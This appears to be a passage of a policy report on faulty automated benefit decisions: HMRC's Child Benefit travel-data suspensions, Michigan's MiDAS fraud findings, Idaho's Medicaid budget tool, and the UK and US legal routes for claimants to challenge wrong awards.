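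### Payment stopped before the questions began

Between August and October, HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries, suspending payment in each case when it sent the first letter. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children would lose £44.95 a week. If claimants did not reply within a month, HMRC ended their award.

HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, three months of bank statements and a summary of medical records from a family doctor. Parents who had never boarded their flight had no return ticket to send. The letter for EEA travellers ran to 14 pages and 73 questions, 27 of them about the claimant's partner. Before the rollout, HMRC had predicted only a "small additional administrational burden" for eligible claimants. It had not tested the long form or consulted its own customer service specialists about the letters.

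HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and judged the evidence. The travel match was therefore decision support. But before suspending a payment, staff removed only cases such as civil servants posted abroad, claimants who had died and claims already under investigation. They no longer checked the most useful record, evidence that the claimant was working in the UK, so having a person take the decision gave families little protection.

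### How HMRC found the error

HMRC tracked the number of ineligible claims and the money saved, but it had no direct measure of how claimants were faring. Complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, but phone calls increased from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes its own and the Guardian's articles about families whom HMRC suspected of emigrating on the basis of airline bookings they had never used.

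By mid-October HMRC knew that dropping the PAYE check had led it to include people wrongly, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2026). Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, and stopped only at the end of the month. About 5,600 of the 23,794 suspensions date from that week or later.

HMRC then ran a simpler PAYE check on the open cases and by mid-November had automatically restored 5,327 payments. It let other claimants confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. It also apologised, gave people four more weeks to reply and backdated the payments it restored. Its chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs that month he was sorry for how HMRC had expanded the checks, according to a summary by Beyond the Vote (2025).

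The auditors compared the results of the two stages as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible in another way | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The 527 people cleared in the pilot did not lose any payments, but all 5,327 in the rollout did. Altogether, HMRC had stopped payments to 14,156 claimants who proved to be eligible. A summary on the National Audit Office's website gives "over 8000", which appears to leave out those cleared by the later PAYE check. In a letter of 2 September, Marks (2026) put the number at about 14,400 as of late July. About 9,300 claimants (39%) had been found ineligible, and 100 cases were open.

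Restoring the PAYE check cleared fewer than four in ten of the eligible claimants. Most of the others would probably have lost payments even if HMRC had kept the check, because it chose to suspend payments first and ask afterwards. In Northern Ireland, 90% of the people investigated (744 of 826) were eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere.

The 39% figure could be too high or too low. HMRC ended the awards of people who did not reply, so some of those it counts as ineligible may have been living in the UK all along. Between March and July, the number it counted as ineligible fell from 9,600 to 9,300 as it reconsidered decisions. HMRC may also have restored some payments wrongly, because the phone calls made it easier for people to confirm eligibility.

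The hit rate also changed greatly as cases closed. At the end of December HMRC had found only 8% of the closed cases ineligible, because families living in the UK had replied quickly. Anyone who judged the exercise then would have thought more than nine in ten flags were wrong.

### Savings, costs and the restart

HMRC commissioned an internal audit, which reported in December 2025 that no single senior official had been responsible for the exercise and that working-level staff had made the main decisions without enough challenge. At a workshop in May, they had agreed to drop the PAYE check and lengthen the letter. HMRC had not formally assessed the risks of these decisions, and it accepts that its oversight was weak.

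HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year. That is roughly £6,300 for each of about 9,500 ineligible claims, or more than two and a half years of payments for two children. The estimate therefore seems to include several years of payments, and it depends on how long HMRC assumes the errors would have lasted. After the pilot, HMRC had forecast savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every pound spent. It has not yet published a revised cost that includes fixing the rollout, and Marks now expects savings below the £350 million in earlier government statements.

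By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants, an average of about £63 each. They were roughly one in 280 of the people whose payments it had wrongly stopped. HMRC offered compensation only to people who could show financial loss or distress, yet it cites the low total as a sign of claimants' experience. Many families may not have known that they could ask, or may have decided that such a small sum was not worth submitting evidence again.

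HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026. It now checks PAYE first, uses ferry and rail records as well as flights, and excludes Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland. Claimants have at least a month to reply before payment stops, and they need to send only tickets and bank statements. In almost half of the first 650 or so cases closed, the claimant was ineligible. If eligible families are again the first to reply, that share will rise as more cases close. HMRC also proposes to search a longer period of travel, this time deliberately, but to exclude absences from before the award began.

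### MiDAS and the averaged wages

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The agency wanted software to settle as many parts of a claim as possible, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a federal appeal about the system.

MiDAS compared claimants' answers with employers' wage records. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefit by the week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. If a worker earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefit for the other eight, this method would assign $500 to every week, and the worker would seem to have hidden wages in all eight weeks of the claim. This is a rule error, and it could recur whenever someone lost a job partway through a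 quarter.

The system then sent the claimant an online multiple-choice questionnaire that did not include the facts behind the suspicion. If the claimant failed to reply or chose certain answers, the system automatically made a finding of fraud that no one reviewed, according to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an earlier appeal. Benefits stopped immediately. Michigan's Auditor General later told the agency to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

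The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. A person accused of dishonestly taking $2,000 would owe $10,000, including the original sum. The agency collected some of these debts by taking part of people's wages or seizing their tax refunds, often without confirming that they had received notice.

### The state's review

The agency ended automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results.

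| Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The review covered cases in which the accused person had not appealed. Another 4,955 cases had already gone through appeals.

The 93% error rate given in many accounts of MiDAS comes from an early review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows. The 85% figure is better evidence because it covers all the computer-only findings that people had not appealed.

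Even so, the reversal rate is not a rate of wrong payments. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They should not have been charged a fourfold penalty, though they may still have owed the original sum. The true share of fraud could also be somewhat higher than the reversals suggest, because the agency reversed findings that depended on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not.

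The 44% reversal rate is a reason not to rely on human review alone. Earlier in 2017 the agency had given reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the original finding rested on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Investigators who accepted the average as proof would have repeated the software's mistake, however carefully they read the file. The reversal rate was lower when an investigator took part, but the computer may have sent investigators stronger cases, so the difference does not show how much their checks helped.

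### Refunds and the Bauserman case

By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Many people received no refund when the agency reversed its findings against them, because it had not yet collected anything from them.

In 2015 Grant Bauserman and other claimants sued the agency for taking their money without due process, the constitutional right to fair notice and a hearing. The case reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice. In July 2022 the court ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages from the state for such violations if state law gives them no other remedy (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022).

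The state agreed that October to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). The news site Bridge Michigan reports that the settlement covers about 3,200 people. That is an average of $6,250 each before any legal fees. Their lawyer said everyone would get back more than they had lost, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event because of the accusation.

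The agency accepts that it wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. The settlement covers only people who had to pay or lost tax refunds without a chance to defend themselves, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Someone who lost benefits or lived for years with a fraud finding but never paid the penalty could therefore receive nothing from it.

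### Michigan since 2015

Trained staff have had to make the fraud findings since August 2015. MiDAS remained in use, and its rules helped to close fraud investigations between 2020 and 2022, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. The state awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS and expected the new system to be fully working in 2025.

Disputes over collection continued even with people making the decisions. FOX 2 Detroit's *Michigan unemployment agency will pay $55M to workers under class-action settlement* reports that the agency later agreed to pay another $55 million to people from whom it had collected money without proper process between March 2020 and April 2024. An audit in December 2023 also identified more than $245 million in potentially improper payments by the agency to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

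### How the two cases compare

| | HMRC, first rollout | Michigan, 2013 to 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Check by a person before payment stopped | Staff suspended payment without checking for a UK job | None in computer-only cases |
| Who had to prove the facts | The parent, with documents showing UK residence | The claimant, often without knowing the reason for suspicion |
| Time to correct | 76% of eligible claimants cleared by mid-November 2025 and 93% by the end of December | Review finished in August 2017, almost four years after the first findings |
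| Money paid | Missed payments, plus £3,200 to 51 people by April 2026 | $20.8 million in refunds, then a $20 million settlement |

HMRC's flags were more accurate than those in DWP's Targeted Case Review, which had a 20% hit rate. But DWP normally keeps paying claimants while they reply, so a false flag takes up their time and worries them more often than it interrupts their income. An agency with an unreliable match can therefore prevent much of the harm by continuing to pay until it has an answer. It will overpay some ineligible people for longer, by about £195 a month in Child Benefit for a family with two children.

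Both agencies also treated a failure to reply as a reason to end payments. A parent who doesn't answer a letter from HMRC may have emigrated, but may also be ill or have moved house. In Michigan, an unanswered questionnaire could lead to a finding of dishonesty, which needs much stronger evidence than a decision to stop payments.

The difference in compensation is harder to interpret. Most HMRC claimants lost weeks or months of payments and then got them back, while Michigan's claimants faced penalties and seizures. The Michigan settlement also took nearly nine years of litigation, and HMRC's claimants have had about one year so far.

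These cases became public because they harmed enough people to attract reporters, auditors and lawyers. A data match that worked well, or one that wrongly stopped 50 payments, would probably have gone unnoticed. The two cases are good evidence of how a faulty record or rule can deprive people of income, but they don't show how often this happens. To measure that, an agency would have to investigate a random sample of stopped payments from all its data-matching exercises, including cases in which the claimant never replied.

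## UK rules on correcting and challenging a wrong decision

Most of the families who wrongly lost their Child Benefit got it back after public pressure led HMRC to change its approach. A person with a single wrong award usually has to seek a correction herself. In the UK she can ask for an internal review, appeal to a tribunal and obtain the data held about her. The rules for DWP benefits apply whether an official or a computer made the decision.

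### Who answers for a computer's decision

The Secretary of State, the minister in charge of DWP, has the power to decide benefit claims. Section 2 of the *Social Security Act 1998* lets an officer, or "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible", use that power on the minister's behalf. The section covers Universal Credit and most other DWP benefits. If a contractor may lawfully take a decision, its computer may too.

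DWP therefore remains responsible for a wrong award even if software caused the error. The claimant only has to show that the award is wrong, and does not have to find out which program failed.

According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the law reform charity JUSTICE, DWP then maintained that it made no automated decisions and used automation only for rules-based processing steps. JUSTICE replied that automation was causing significant errors in many cases. DWP now accepts that it makes automated decisions in some services.

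Section 2 does not make every automated decision lawful. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that without proper human oversight DWP may be unlawfully delegating its authority, or fettering its discretion by applying a fixed policy with no room for exceptions. The risk is small when software takes 55p off an award for each pound of earnings, because the regulations leave nothing to judge. It is greater when the regulations require judgement, for instance on whether an employer's wage reports are too unreliable to use.

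### From the notice to the tribunal

Suppose software misreads Ms Dunn's payslip, and on 10 June 2026 DWP notifies her of an award of £727.69 instead of £876.19. She needs to know which wage DWP used. For Universal Credit, the statement of reasons is in the online account, according to Citizens Advice's *Challenging a benefit decision*. If she cannot find it, she can ask DWP for one, and DWP can extend her deadline for a challenge if it agrees to send it.

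Ms Dunn's next step is mandatory reconsideration, DWP's free internal review. According to the government's guide *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, a claimant can ask for one because DWP made an error or missed evidence, or simply because she wants the decision looked at again. Ms Dunn can send the request through her Universal Credit journal. A different decision maker then considers the case, as Turn2us' *Challenging Department for Work and Pensions benefit decisions* explains. If she attaches the payslip, the dispute over £1,250 and £1,520 should take a few minutes to settle.

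If DWP revises the decision in her favour, the change takes effect from the date of the original decision, according to Perth and Kinross Council's *Mandatory reconsiderations and re-determinations*. She would receive the missing £148.50.

If DWP refuses, it issues a mandatory reconsideration notice, and she can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP. Age UK's *How to challenge a benefit decision* notes that she can do this online, using the notice. Aberdeen City Council's *Challenging a benefit decision* gives the time limit as one month from the date of the notice, with an extension of up to 12 months in certain circumstances. If DWP dated the notice 20 August 2026, her deadlines would be:

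| Step | Normal deadline | Latest date, with good reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for mandatory reconsideration on any ground | 10 July 2026 | 10 July 2027 |
| Appeal to the tribunal | 20 September 2026 | 20 September 2027 |
| Ask for revision because of official error | None | None |

The tribunal looks at the evidence afresh and can replace the award with the right one. But its decision binds DWP only in Ms Dunn's case. If the same software has misread 5,000 other payslips, her win does not oblige DWP to look for them. Only the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law, sets precedents that DWP must follow for other claimants.

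Most wage figures come from HMRC's feed, and a claimant who disputes one may need an extra step before she can seek reconsideration. Under the decisions and appeals regulations of 2013, a change in Universal Credit caused by HMRC's earnings data takes effect without any further decision by DWP. So she has to ask DWP for a decision first, which it should give within 14 days or as soon as practicable afterwards. A claimant can easily spend weeks complaining in her journal about a wrong wage without starting a formal challenge.

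### Errors that DWP can correct at any time

After 13 months, a claimant can start a revision only on specific grounds, as CPAG explains, and a general complaint that the decision was wrong is not enough. DWP gives its decision makers the example of a claimant who hears of a decision on 21 May 2018 and asks for a higher rate on 19 August 2019, about 15 months later. The decision maker should refuse to consider the request because the claimant does not allege official error.

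Official error is the most useful of these grounds for someone harmed by software. The 2013 regulations define it much as DWP's statistics do, as an error made by an officer to which nobody outside the departments materially contributed. The definition does not mention computers, but section 2 makes an officer responsible for the computer's operation, so a payslip misread by software should qualify. A claimant making a late request should call the mistake an official error and explain it, because the outcome in DWP's example depends on what the claimant argued.

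Two wrong awards of the same size can therefore have different time limits for correction. If DWP's software misread a clear payslip, Ms Dunn could ask for a correction three years later. If her employer reported the wrong wage, she would normally have at most 13 months, because someone outside the departments caused the error. A blurred photograph would be borderline, because DWP could argue that she had contributed to the mistake.

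Official errors also exclude errors of law that only come to light when a court or the Upper Tribunal later rules on the point. An outdated work allowance in the code would still count as an official error, because the program departed from regulations that were already clear. But if the software correctly applied DWP's mistaken reading of the law, a claimant who waits for someone else to challenge that reading successfully may lose her arrears.

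### Getting the extracted data

Ms Dunn may want to see what the software took from her payslip. Article 15 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), the main data protection law, lets her obtain, free of charge, a copy of her personal data and information about how DWP uses it. A representative can apply with her written authority, but a journalist or neighbour cannot obtain the data this way.

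She should ask for the payslip image, the wage extracted from it, and any record of when the software read the image or what confidence score it gave the reading. Some of this may be metadata, meaning data about the file or the process. National Law Review's *New ICO Guidance on AI-Assisted SARs* reports that if someone asks specifically for metadata, the organisation must consider whether it is personal data and, if so, search for it. The search only has to be reasonable and proportionate.

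DWP has a month to reply to a request for data, and can take two more if the request is complex. The normal deadline for requesting reconsideration is also one month, so a claimant who waits for the data before challenging the award could easily miss it. An appeal is another way to get the evidence, because the tribunal's rules require DWP to send the tribunal all the relevant documents it has and copy them to the claimant.

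The right to have inaccurate data corrected is useful but limited. Changing £1,520 to £1,250 in the record does not itself alter an award DWP has already made, so Ms Dunn would still need DWP to revise the decision.

### Why appeal results are not an error rate

Ministry of Justice statistics show that in recent years tribunals have found for the claimant in more than half of the Personal Independence Payment appeals that reached a hearing. This figure covers only those appeals, so it doesn't measure how often DWP gets Personal Independence Payment decisions wrong overall.

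Suppose DWP makes 10,000 decisions, 1,000 of them wrong. 300 people take their case to a hearing, and 180 of them win. The success rate at hearings is 60%, successful appeals amount to 1.8% of all decisions, and the true error rate is 10%. None of these percentages can be worked out from the other two.

People with strong cases and large sums at stake are more likely to appeal, which raises the success rate. Many people who lose £8.80 a month to an outdated work allowance will never notice, and so won't appeal. Claimants may also bring new evidence, or describe their condition more fully in person than they did on a form, so a tribunal can change a decision that was reasonable on the evidence DWP had. Reconsideration results have the same problems, and DWP is also judging its own work.

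Challenges are still useful for finding faults. If DWP recorded whether software had supplied the disputed fact, it could spot a cluster of successful challenges about wages taken from payslips and check how the software extracts those figures.

### Recovering an overpayment

Under section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992, DWP can recover any Universal Credit overpayment, even one caused entirely by its own error. If the software had understated Ms Dunn's wage for a year, DWP could reclaim the whole £1,782 even though she had sent a correct payslip every month.

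For several other benefits, including Personal Independence Payment and the State Pension, DWP can generally recover an overpayment only if someone misrepresented or failed to disclose a material fact. The taxpayer therefore bears the cost of official error, whereas under Universal Credit the claimant does. That is hard to justify when the claimant had no means of spotting the mistake and has already spent the money on rent.

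DWP can waive a debt, and its guidance on recovering overpayments allows it to consider the claimant's health and finances, but it treats waiver as exceptional. In 2023 the High Court held that DWP had acted unlawfully in refusing to waive the debt of K, a woman it had overpaid by more than £8,000. DWP staff had assured her that she was entitled to the money.

A claimant can appeal to the tribunal about whether DWP overpaid her and by how much, but not against a decision to recover the money or a refusal to waive it. To challenge those, she needs judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. She must apply promptly, within three months at the latest, and will probably need a lawyer, which few people would take on for a sum like £1,782.

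Correcting an award does not compensate the claimant for a missed rent payment or months of worry, but DWP can make discretionary special payments for maladministration, such as serious delay or wrong advice. A claimant unhappy with DWP's response to a complaint can go to the Independent Case Examiner and then, through an MP, to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which can recommend compensation but cannot order it. Such payments may be small. HMRC's payments for the Child Benefit errors averaged about £63.

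### Meaningful human involvement

Data protection law adds safeguards for significant decisions that software makes alone. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the rules in Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. As the solicitor Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the law has moved from generally banning such decisions, with narrow exceptions, to permitting them with safeguards.

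A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. It is "based solely on automated processing" if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but organisations assessing it must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

In its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the regulator, the ICO, expects a person to review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. That person should also have enough training to understand the system's limits. Spot checks do not count, because the unchecked decisions still have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count either.

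A DWP caseworker who examines a flagged request for an advance before approving or declining it would probably meet this test. The HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit without looking for a UK job would have struggled to meet it, although they acted before the new rules took effect. The test depends on what staff do with each case, so an agency that records only their approval cannot show that it has met the test. The ICO tells organisations to record how the person was involved, which is sensible because its draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence of inconsistent practice.

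### The four safeguards

When a significant decision is solely automated, the organisation must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), another part of the draft guidance, calls for an explanation of the particular decision, not a general privacy notice. Ms Dunn's explanation would need to show that DWP had counted £1,520 and taken the figure from her payslip. This could help her more than benefit law, which prescribes no form for the notice of a decision. The ICO also recommends an audit trail of the main decision points and expects a response to any challenge within a month, or three months in complex cases.

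The person who reviews the decision needs access to the original facts as well as the software's output. The ICO also advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change decisions, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system.

It is unclear how far these safeguards cover the monthly Universal Credit calculation. The draft guidance excludes some systems that apply a simple rule that a person has set, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. In another of its examples, software decides whether someone is entitled to a benefit and how much they get. The guidance treats this as a solely automated decision, but that software uses profiling, which the Universal Credit calculation does not. DWP could argue that its program only applies Parliament's rules, though this argument would be weaker for software that interprets a payslip.

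Excluding the calculation would be a poor result, because an error in even simple code can leave people without money for rent. The practical effect would be limited as long as DWP keeps to its policy of building review or appeal into every benefit process, even where data protection law does not require it. People would mainly lose the right to an explanation.

### Health data

The law is stricter about "special category" data, which include information on health, ethnicity and religion. An organisation may base a significant, solely automated decision on such data only if the person explicitly consents, or if the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Without that consent, the organisation also needs a reason of substantial public interest under Article 9(2)(g) of the UK GDPR.

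"Authorised by law" is a broad requirement. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026), Parliament need not have approved automation for the specific purpose. A general legal power may be enough if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to use it. Section 2 of the 1998 Act gives DWP unusually clear authority, so DWP should be able to pass this part of the test.

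The public interest condition is less straightforward. DWP's privacy charter bases most of the department's use of sensitive data on a different provision, Article 9(2)(b), which concerns social security and does not satisfy the new rule on solely automated decisions. DWP could probably meet a substantial public interest condition, and the charter allows for other grounds in some cases, but the charter does not identify which ground would cover an automated award that depends partly on a person's health.

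The charter is also out of date. DWP last revised it in September 2025, and it still limits all solely automated decisions to the three grounds in the old Article 22. For decisions that don't use sensitive data, the current law is looser than DWP tells claimants.

### Guidance still to come

The ICO (2026) consulted on its draft guidance from 31 March to 29 May. The final version is due in winter 2026, according to the ICO's list of guidance in development. On 13 November, in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the ICO still described its work on automated decisions as forthcoming. By then the regulator had formally become the Information Commission, with the same powers and initials (National Law Review, *The ICO’s New Name and Governance Structure*).

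A statutory code on AI and automated decisions should carry more weight, because courts will have to take it into account where relevant. Regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the regulator to prepare the code, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, but it is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

### The argument over the new rules

The government argues that clearer and more permissive rules let organisations automate routine work while people keep the right to object. DWP says automated decisions improve accuracy, speed up payments and free staff to help claimants. Claimants can also ask for a human review, as Western told MPs.

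People have waited about two years for an SSA employee to deal with an earnings alert. A quick automated decision with a working right of review could serve many of them better.

Critics doubt that the review will work. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch told Big Issue that a person without the right training or an understanding of the system can become "a sort of rubber stamp". The experiments on automation bias support her concern. Unlike the old ban, the safeguards also protect only people who use them, which leaves out anyone too ill to open a letter.

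The Act also lets ministers make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The government could use this power to tighten the test, or to declare that a brief approval by one of its own caseworkers is enough.

A dispute from before the reform shows how hard it can be to establish whether a person was involved in a decision. In a legal letter published by the Public Law Project (2024), the Work Rights Centre, a charity, claimed there was credible evidence that DWP was suspending some Universal Credit payments automatically. It argued partly that there were too many suspensions for caseworkers to have considered them properly. DWP has said publicly that people are involved before such decisions are made. The number of suspensions is grounds for suspicion but does not prove automation, and DWP's records of what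 its staff did would be far better evidence.

### The equality duty

The public sector equality duty, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. It governs how DWP reaches its decisions and does not guarantee equal results. According to the article in Counsel, DWP will find it difficult to show due regard if it did not expressly consider equality when designing an algorithm, particularly if it cannot explain how the system reached a decision.

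In 2020, the Court of Appeal applied the public sector equality duty to facial recognition software used by South Wales Police. It found that the force had broken the law by never taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier's wish to keep its training data secret did not excuse this failure. By that standard, DWP's fairness assessments of its advances model are a necessary start, but DWP could test only one of the nine protected characteristics.

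A successful challenge would usually force DWP to reconsider its use of the tool. It would not by itself correct any claimant's award.

### Johnson and the limits of a computerised rule

The four mothers in *Johnson*, the 2020 case about two paydays in one assessment period, had to challenge the rule rather than their wage figures, which were all accurate.

The High Court had found in the mothers' favour by interpreting the regulations more flexibly. The Court of Appeal rejected that interpretation and held that the regulations did count wages in the period when the claimant received them. But it still ruled for the mothers, because no reasonable minister would have left the regulations without a solution for people in their position. The problem was predictable, affected many people, and discouraged the steady work that Universal Credit exists to encourage. DWP's wish to keep a simple automated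 system did not outweigh this.

The judges deliberately kept the ruling narrow, and a later case shows how narrow it is. Sharon Pantellerisco was paid every four weeks, so in most months her counted earnings fell just short of the amount that would have exempted her from the benefit cap, a limit on total benefits. Someone paid monthly for the same job would have been exempt. The High Court found this irrational too, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2021. It accepted that the government could choose a simple rule suited to automation, even if the rule was hard on some people.

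An automated rule can therefore be crude and still be lawful. To challenge it successfully, a claimant has to show that its effects are so arbitrary that no reasonable minister could have accepted them, and few will be able to.

### Bank data and the 2025 Act

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 gives DWP a new source of automated matches. It lets DWP require banks to search for accounts that receive Universal Credit, Pension Credit or Employment and Support Allowance and show signs that the holder may not qualify, such as savings above the limit. The Act bars banks from sending DWP details of what people spend.

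A match of this kind can flag someone who is still entitled to benefit. Someone with £17,000 in the bank is over the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit, but may be holding money for a relative or have recently received injury compensation, which may not count towards the limit. The bank's search cannot identify these exceptions. During the Bill's passage, ministers promised that a match would not be treated as proof and that a DWP official would take any decision affecting a benefit. Chaggar objected that the search would still cover every customer's account and pass on people's details because an algorithm had flagged them.

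The Act requires an independent person to review DWP's use of the power, with reports to Parliament. The reviewer could do most good by publishing how many matches led to a correction, how many people were entitled after all and how many lost payments while DWP checked. Figures like these would have exposed HMRC's mistake with travel data much earlier.

The Act also lets DWP order money to be taken directly from the bank account of someone who owes it a debt and is no longer on benefits or on a payroll from which it could deduct. Because DWP can recover Universal Credit overpayments caused by official error, this power could affect people who did nothing wrong, years after they left the benefit. Anyone subject to an order can ask for a review and then appeal.

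### Oversight by auditors and Parliament

The National Audit Office can examine DWP's systems and see evidence that no claimant could obtain, but it cannot change an award. The parliamentary committees that question ministers and officials about its findings cannot change one either. The ICO can investigate complaints and enforce data protection law, but it does not decide who is entitled to a benefit.

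Tribunals can correct an individual award within months, but they hear only the cases people bring. DWP holds the reconsideration requests, the tribunal decisions and the software's records, so it is the only body that could trace a successful challenge back to a fault and then search for everyone else affected. Its transparency records for individual tools do not show whether it does this.

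## US rules on correcting and challenging a wrong decision

American claimants can rely on the Constitution as well as benefit law. Neither a state nor the federal government may take a person's property without due process of law, and courts treat a benefit that a person already receives as property. An agency that cuts the benefit must therefore give fair notice and a chance to object, whether an employee or a program made the decision. Whether it must do so before the money stops depends largely on the benefit.

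### Hearings before a benefit stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), people on means-tested welfare in New York City challenged how the city ended their payments. It gave them seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but they could put their case in person only after the money had stopped. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to take place before payments stopped. Recipients must receive the reasons in advance and be able to speak, present evidence, question hostile witnesses and bring their own lawyer. An impartial official must then decide on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result. The Court's main concern was that a person wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on during an appeal.

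Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court refused to extend this right to Social Security disability insurance. SSA had stopped George Eldridge's benefit after a state agency decided from his questionnaire and medical reports that he was no longer disabled. He could see the file and reply in writing before payments stopped, and have a full hearing afterwards. The Court held that this was enough, although people then waited more than a year for a hearing decision. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, and the Court thought written medical reports were more reliable evidence than the disputed personal facts in many welfare cases.

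Courts still consider the three factors from *Mathews*: how much the person stands to lose; how likely the existing procedure is to produce a wrong result, and how much extra safeguards would help; and what those safeguards would cost the government.

### A misread payslip under the three factors

Mr Reyes, an invented recipient of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), earns $485 a month and has no other income. Software reads his payslip as $845. SSI ignores the first $85 of his monthly earnings and counts half of the rest, so the mistake costs him $180 a month.

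The recipient's interest is strong because SSI, like the New York payments, goes to people with very little money. The risk of error depends on how often the software misreads a wage and whether anyone compares the figure with the payslip. Requiring staff to make that comparison would help a great deal and take little time. Suppose the software's readings would cut 10,000 payments, and 5% of those readings are wrong. At two minutes a payslip, staff would need about 333 hours to check them all and would prevent 500 wrong cuts, which works out to 40 minutes for each cut prevented.

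A court would probably require SSA at least to tell Mr Reyes which wage it had used and where it got the figure. SSI's rules already go further. They follow *Goldberg* and keep his payment at the old level if he appeals quickly.

Mistakes in reading medical evidence are harder to assess. The Court in *Mathews* treated written medical reports as reliable, but it assumed that the person deciding the case had read them. If an adjudicator sees only the pages a search tool selected, that assumption is weaker, and a claimant would have a better argument for seeing what the tool missed.

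### Idaho's budget formula

The best court account of a faulty benefits formula concerns Idaho's Medicaid programme, which pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for care in an institution. An assessor records each person's needs, and software called the budget tool uses the answers to set an annual spending limit. The tool starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts an amount for each answer.

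In July 2011 Idaho changed the weights, reduced the fixed sum from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, and added an item for the person's living situation. Many budgets fell, and the notices gave the new amount but no reason for the change. The state called the reasons trade secrets, according to the ACLU of Idaho's page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, written by the participants' lawyers.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal appeals court upheld an order that restored participants' old budgets until the state sent proper notices (Judges Smith and Clifton, 2015). The state had argued that calculating a lower budget took nothing from anyone, since a participant could still appeal. The court disagreed because the budget capped the services a person could receive, so a lower figure was already a loss, and because people could not appeal without knowing the reasons for it.

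The trial court then examined the tool itself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state built it from 3,512 participants' records, of which the software could use only 733. Many of the others had obvious errors, missing assessments or identity numbers that matched nobody. One listed a budget of $24 million. The court puts the unused share at 66%, but this seems to leave out the first 1,300 records that the state discarded, which would bring the share to 79%.

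The state estimated that the tool set budgets too low for up to 15% of participants, or about 540 of some 3,600 people. It had never checked the actual number, and it had not recalculated the tool each year, although it knew this was necessary. It had also abolished the manual review, in which staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered (not 62% of all budgets).

The appeal process could not make up for these faults. Participants had to show that they needed more money for "health and safety", a term no regulation defined, and the state did not explain its refusals. Hearing officers could not change a budget, and they refused to make the state produce the scored assessment booklet because its publisher held the copyright. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator to help them.

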